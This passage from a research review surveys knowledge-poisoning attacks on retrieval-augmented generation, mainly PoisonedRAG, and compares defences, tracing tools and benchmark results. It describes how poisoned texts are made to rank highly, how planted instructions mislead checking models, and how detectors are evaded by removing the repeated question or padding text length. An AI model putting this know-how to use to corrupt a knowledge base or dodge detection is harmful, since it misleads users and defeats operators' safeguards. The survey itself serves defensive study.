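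RAGForensics retrieves the top-k texts for the reported question and asks a language model whether each one pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether it is true. It sets aside the texts that do and retrieves again, because other poisoned texts may rank just below the top-k and would replace the ones removed. It stops once it has found k texts that appear harmless.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on two versions of PoisonedRAG and on planted instructions, using 50 wrong answers for each attack on each dataset. It classified 97.4–99.6% of texts correctly, missing at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of the clean ones. These rates apply to the few texts it examined for each question. Across a whole database, a false-alarm rate of 2.7% would flag 27,000 of every million clean texts, too many for the method to be useful.

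Some wrong answers come from gaps in the model's knowledge. To check for these, RAGForensics removes the texts it has flagged and asks the question again. If the wrong answer comes back, an attack was probably not the cause. The system cannot trace untargeted attacks, in which the poisoned texts produce random wrong answers, because the reported answer gives too little information about which texts are responsible.

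In the second study, *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), Zhang, Xin and colleagues found a more serious gap. They tested RAGForensics against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer, including BadRAG and Phantom. On Natural Questions, it missed 61–80% of the poisoned texts. After they removed the texts it flagged, the attacks still succeeded 68–93% of the time. They suggest that instructions in the poisoned texts misled the language model doing the checking. The original RAGForensics study had tried a milder version, adding a sentence that claimed the text supported the correct answer, with little effect.

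Their replacement, RAGOrigin, takes the same input but doesn't ask a model for its opinion of each text. It works in three steps:

1. It ranks the database by similarity to the question and takes the texts in batches of k. The language model answers from each batch alone, and the search stops when only half of the batches so far have reproduced the wrong answer. If k is five and the five poisoned texts rank first, the first batch reproduces the answer, the second does not, and the search ends with ten candidates. Ten poisoned texts at the top would extend it to 20.
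2. It gives each candidate three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from the text, and how well that model can predict the wrong answer from the text and the question. It puts the scores on a common scale and averages them.
3. It divides the candidates into two clusters by average score and labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

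The first two scores correspond to PoisonedRAG's retrieval condition and the third to its generation condition. A text that scores low on all three is unlikely to work as an attack, so the defence is hard to evade.

Across nine attacks and five datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean candidates and missed less than 1% of the poisoned ones. Deleting the texts it flagged reduced every attack's success rate to 1% or less. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs. Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who had full knowledge of the method and disguised their texts in three ways. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still wrongly flagged at most 4% of the clean candidates and missed none of the poisoned ones.

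Because the last step divides the texts into two clusters, it always produces a higher-scoring cluster, even if none of the texts is poisoned. When Zhang and colleagues limited the search to the top five texts, the method missed 48% of PoisonedRAG's black-box texts, probably because nearly all five were poisoned and the clustering had to label some of them clean. Conversely, if the model was wrong without any attack, RAGOrigin would still label some clean texts as poisoned. The operator must therefore first establish that an attack took place, which the paper treats as a separate problem.

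Both systems also depend on user reports, so they miss the attacks that matter most, those whose false answers everyone believes. *Who Taught the Lie?* assumes that users report honestly. Someone who reported a correct answer as wrong might get the system to delete the true texts it was based on, and so attack the database without adding anything to it.

### TracLLM, from PoisonedRAG's own authors

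Wei Zou, Runpeng Geng and Jinyuan Jia, who worked on PoisonedRAG, also helped develop *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a tool for finding which parts of a long input contributed most to a model's output. It can be used on correct outputs as well as wrong ones, and on inputs that don't come from a RAG system. TracLLM examines only the texts that the model received, so it would not find poisoned texts in the database that had not been retrieved.

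Testing every text thoroughly would take too long, so TracLLM searches by groups. With 50 retrieved texts and a limit of five suspects, it starts with eight groups of six or seven texts. It scores each group, keeps the five with the highest scores, splits them in half and repeats until each group contains a single text. The main score is based on the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a joint result. TracLLM adds the groups to the input in many random orders and records how much each one raises the probability of the output. For each group, it averages only the largest fifth of these increases, because a text that works only in combination with another has no effect when it is added before the other.

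Wang and colleagues prove that a basic version of this search finds all the responsible texts in two idealised cases, where the output either requires all of those texts or appears if any one of them is present. The limit on suspects must also be at least as large as the number of responsible texts. The proof doesn't fully apply to PoisonedRAG's texts. Each is meant to work alone, as in the second case, but in the original experiments a single one among four other texts succeeded only about half the time.

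With five PoisonedRAG texts among 50, TracLLM found 89% of the poisoned texts on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 79% on MS-MARCO. When Wang and colleagues planted three texts and removed the five that TracLLM ranked highest, the ASR fell from 50% to 7% on Natural Questions, from 68% to 19% on HotpotQA and from 39% to 16% on MS-MARCO. Without an attack, the model gave the same false answers 5%, 17% and 9% of the time, so little of the attack's effect remained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

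A much simpler method, which scores each text by how likely the model is to give the same output from that text alone, came close to TracLLM. It found 87% of the poisoned texts on Natural Questions and took about two seconds per answer, compared with 144 for TracLLM. TracLLM's advantage was greater when there were fewer poisoned texts. With only one, TracLLM found it 92% of the time and the simple method 78%. When the attack needed two texts in combination, TracLLM found 91% of them and the simple method 36%. However, TracLLM always flags five texts, so when only one is poisoned, at least four of the five are flagged wrongly.

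## Independent tests that use PoisonedRAG as a baseline

Zou and colleagues measured a black-box ASR of 97% on Natural Questions. Other groups ran the same attack on the same dataset, also with five poisoned texts per question, and measured ASRs from 62% to 95%. The ASR depends more on which model wrote the poisoned texts, which questions the researchers chose and how they scored the answers than on retrieval. Even in the tests with low ASRs, the poisoned texts took more than 90% of the retrieved places.

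### Why the attack scored 62%

The lowest figure comes from *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, RAG Security Bench, runs 13 attacks and seven defences on the same system, which uses Contriever to retrieve the top five texts and GPT-4o-mini as the language model. It uses PoisonedRAG's three datasets plus SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). The benchmark tests PoisonedRAG independently, but it also ranks CorruptRAG, an attack developed by the same team.

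Zhang and colleagues ran the code released with PoisonedRAG. They first attribute the lower score to replacing PaLM 2, a language model that Google has withdrawn. Their follow-up experiment suggests that the model writing the poisoned texts matters more. GPT-4 wrote them in the original study, but the benchmark used GPT-4o-mini, which often failed to produce a text that met the generation condition within the allowed tries. When GPT-4 wrote the texts and GPT-4o-mini still answered the questions, the ASR rose from 62% to 79%. With GPT-4.1 writing, it reached 84%.

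They kept GPT-4o-mini as the default because attacking Natural Questions cost about $10 with it and $390 with GPT-4. For 100 questions, $390 is about $4 each, which many attackers could afford, so the benchmark's main figures understate the threat.

Even the best combination of models reached only 85%. With GPT-4 both writing and answering, the ASR was 80%, compared with 97% in the original paper, or 92% by that paper's manual count. PoisonedRAG's original 100 questions may have been easier to attack than most, which may account for some of the difference. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) used PoisonedRAG's released files and measured 92% on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used the same retriever and model but sampled its own 500 questions, and measured 73%. It also counted only the first sentence of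 each reply, which would lower the score somewhat.

### Adding correct texts

Zhang and colleagues also made two expanded versions of each dataset, adding five correct texts per target question in one and 30 in the other. The table gives the ASR for black-box PoisonedRAG and for the rewritten version of CorruptRAG.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG | with 5 added | with 30 added | CorruptRAG | with 5 added | with 30 added |
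|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% | 96% | 65% | 33% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% | 91% | 48% | 18% |

Part of the drop happened at retrieval. On Natural Questions, poisoned texts took 96% of the retrieved places in the original database, 48% after the first expansion and 19% after the second. The model's choice of answer mattered too, since PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 11% of questions after the first expansion, when poisoned texts still filled nearly half the places. In the original paper, two poisoned texts out of five had succeeded on 76%, probably because few of the other three supported the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the ordinary database supplied only one such text for most Natural Questions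 queries. The CorruptRAG paper's complaint that PoisonedRAG struggles when correct texts are plentiful therefore holds up on five datasets.

Zhang and colleagues suggest enriching a database in this way as a simple defence. However, as in the CorruptRAG experiment, this requires knowing the attacker's questions in advance. GPT-4o-mini wrote the added texts for those exact questions, and each began with the question, the same technique PoisonedRAG uses to get its texts retrieved. The results are weaker evidence for the defence than for the idea that a subject covered by many accurate pages is harder to poison than an obscure one.

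The success rate of CorruptRAG's fixed-wording version fell from 89% on Natural Questions to 14% and then zero on the expanded datasets, because the retriever hardly ever returned its texts. The paper's introduction wrongly says that this version kept a high success rate on those datasets. Only the rewritten version did, and the retrieval scores show that the benchmark helped it by planting several CorruptRAG texts per question, instead of the one used in its original tests.

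### BadRAG and Phantom depend on the similarity score

BadRAG made the system refuse only 35% of triggered questions on Natural Questions, and Phantom had no effect. Both attacks were designed for dot-product scoring, but the benchmark used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the dot product, BadRAG's success rate rose to 81% on Natural Questions, 77% on HotpotQA and 72% on MS-MARCO, and Phantom's rose to 97% on all three.

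The 97% is far above the 11–25% that Phantom reported with GPT-4. The benchmark's version may be a different attack. Zhang and colleagues describe it as BadRAG with another optimisation objective, so it probably provokes refusals as BadRAG does rather than by a direct command. They also planted more than one document, whereas Phantom was designed to use only one. They tested both attacks only on refusal, leaving out BadRAG's slanted answers and Phantom's insults and data leaks.

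### Retesting the defences

With no attack, the benchmark's system answered 82% of its Natural Questions items correctly. Black-box PoisonedRAG and the seven defences gave these results:

| Defence | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing the question | 62% | 25% |
| Removing texts with unusually long vectors | 61% | 27% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% |
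| Astute RAG | 58% | 39% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 39% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% |

TrustRAG was by far the most effective defense, but Zhang and colleagues found that it greatly reduced accuracy. In most settings, its accuracy was more than 20 points below that of an undefended system that was not under attack. In its logs, the first stage often discarded all five retrieved texts even when every one was genuine. This conflicts with TrustRAG's own paper, in which the full system improved accuracy on clean data. The expanded datasets probably exaggerate the problem, because TrustRAG removes texts that are too similar, and the added correct texts all came from one model and opened with the same question. But Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, ran TrustRAG's first stage on four collections, including medical, financial and legal texts, and found that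 it removed 24% of the clean ones.

The results for RobustRAG conflict more sharply. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) also tested it against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions in *ShieldRAG*, a paper about another defence. RobustRAG lowered the ASR from 95% to 73% with GPT-4o and from 93% to 76% with Llama 3.1 8B, but the ASR rose slightly with Mistral Nemo 12B, from 91% to 95%. These high figures are expected, since five poisoned texts in a top five are well outside RobustRAG's guarantee. The benchmark's 31% is more surprising. It may be low because GPT-4o-mini's poisoned texts were weak, and under RobustRAG a text that can't persuade the model alone contributes little to the final answer. The two groups agree on TrustRAG, for which Wei and colleagues measured an ASR of 0–4% on the same questions.

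### Rerankers

Many working RAG systems include a component that PoisonedRAG's main experiments lacked. A reranker is a second, slower model that reads the question and each candidate text together and reorders the candidates before the language model sees them. Yang and colleagues had the retriever fetch 100 texts and the reranker choose the best five. They trained the reranker only on harmless data, using 1,000 questions that they kept separate from the test. The table shows the ASR on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B and two different rerankers:

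| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| Plain disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| Planted instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |

The rerankers also raised the share of correct answers when there was no attack, from 33.4% to 37.4% and 41.4%.

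Yang and colleagues call this a "free lunch" defence, but before reranking they also appended the user's question to every candidate text. PoisonedRAG's texts already contain the question, which gives them an advantage in retrieval, and this extra step gives every other text the same advantage. The main results do not separate the effect of this step from that of the reranker. The defence weakened plain disinformation, which lacks the question, much less than it weakened PoisonedRAG, and afterwards the two attacks performed about equally well. This suggests that the defence mostly cancelled the benefit of including the question and did little against false passages that were relevant without it.

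Yang and colleagues also built a stronger attack with rerankers in mind, and it restored the success rate to about 70% on these questions.

They then added RobustRAG or TrustRAG to the system with the MiniLM reranker. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 34.8% to 28.8% with RobustRAG and 21.8% with TrustRAG. TrustRAG's rate is higher than the benchmark's 5%, but the reranker had already removed most of the poisoned texts, leaving about one in the top five on average, which is TrustRAG's hardest case. Both defences also slowed the system much more than their original papers reported. Answering 100 questions took 3.4 minutes without them, 16.8 minutes with TrustRAG (about five times as long) and 25.3 minutes with RobustRAG (about seven times as long).

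### Detecting the question instead of the lie

The question inside each poisoned text can also make a detector look better than it is, because the detector can do well by detecting the repeated question without identifying any false content. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight, including those of TrustRAG, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, used PoisonedRAG texts containing the target question word for word.

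Kumar and Sahaym tested this by deleting only the question from PoisonedRAG's released texts. The retriever still returned 93% of them, so the attacker loses little by leaving the question out. They then ran RAGuard, a filter that looks for uneven wording and unusual similarity to the question. The share of poisoned texts it missed rose from 19% to 76%. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random poisoned text as more suspicious than a random clean one, fell less sharply, from 0.95 to 0.76. A filter can therefore keep some ability to rank texts while missing most of the poisoned ones.

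Length can also reveal which texts are poisoned. In a medical collection where the poisoned texts differed in length from the clean ones, TrustRAG's first stage missed none of them. After Kumar and Sahaym padded the poisoned texts to normal length with shuffled, meaningless words, it missed 83%. They did not retest RAGForensics or RAGOrigin, so it is unclear how much those two methods depend on the repeated question. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how many clean texts the defence removed at the setting it would use in practice.

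### What counts as a successful attack

A success rate also depends on what researchers count as giving the attacker's answer. To study this, Dahal and Xiong had a system answer each question under four matched conditions:

- clean texts, no defence
- clean texts, with the defence
- poisoned texts, no defence
- poisoned texts, with the defence

The question, the target answer and the model are the same in every condition. Comparing the two poisoned conditions shows which target answers the defence prevented and which it introduced. The net benefit is the number prevented minus the number introduced. The clean conditions show how often the target answer appears without an attack. On HotpotQA, it appeared in 17 of 100 replies.

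With one poisoned text per question on HotpotQA, the target answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies when no defense was used. TrustRAG removed it from 20 of those replies but introduced it in 20 others, so the total was still 60. Counting only the prevented cases would suggest that TrustRAG had reduced the total by a third.

However, these figures come from string matching, the scoring method that PoisonedRAG used. When GPT-4o-mini instead judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, it counted 35 such replies without a defence and 11 with TrustRAG. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 replies whose string-matching result had changed. TrustRAG appeared to prevent the false answer in 20 of them and had really done so in 16. It appeared to introduce the false answer in the other 20 but had really done so in only six. In the remaining 14, the system had named the false answer while questioning or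 rejecting it. String matching therefore penalises a defence for explaining why a claim is doubtful. It can even reverse a ranking. On Natural Questions, string matching put TrustRAG slightly behind a version of RobustRAG (46 target answers against 42), while GPT-4o-mini's judgements put it well ahead (7 against 20).

In a blind check, 64 of the judge's 69 definite verdicts on endorsement matched those of human readers, but the judge gave no definite verdict on another 26 replies. It also gave no definite verdict on whether TrustRAG's answers were correct for 147 of 200 unattacked HotpotQA questions, so the test can't show whether TrustRAG harms ordinary use. Dahal and Xiong also adapted the defences to a common system rather than reproducing them exactly.

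Two of their other results are clearer. With one poisoned text, telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements of the false answer from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. The second result concerns detectors that refuse to answer when the spread of retrieval scores is unusual. With one poisoned text on HotpotQA, two such detectors caught 59 of the 60 replies containing the target answer. With five, they caught none of 96. A single poisoned text can stand out by scoring far above the genuine ones, but when poisoned texts fill the top five, their scores are all similar. A defence tested with only one number of poisoned texts may therefore fail completely with another.

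### Tests in 2026

PoisonedRAG was still a standard test in 2026. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) call using it to test defences "a common practice". Their own defence stops the model from relating retrieved texts to one another as it reads them. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it cut the success rate of a single poisoned text on Natural Questions from 41% to 17%. Wei and colleagues used PoisonedRAG to test ShieldRAG, which drafts an answer from each text and then searches again for evidence about each draft. They measured an ASR of 2% with GPT-4o on the same dataset. *GuardRAG* (2026) ran the attack on six models, including the more recent GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. *ToxicRAG* (2026) compares a new attack with PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, and finds that those two often did better at retrieval but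 usually changed fewer answers.

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, cites PoisonedRAG but tests a different attack, in which two planted documents work together to make the model give harmful instructions. He put both documents directly into the model's input for 15 scenarios. The attack succeeded in seven with GPT-5.3, nine with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few to rank GPT-5.3 and Claude, and the results again depend on how success is scored. Thornton counted successes partly by how much of the planted text reappeared in the reply. When a model judged whether the replies were unsafe, it flagged five of GPT-5.3's, one of Claude's and 14 of Llama 4's.
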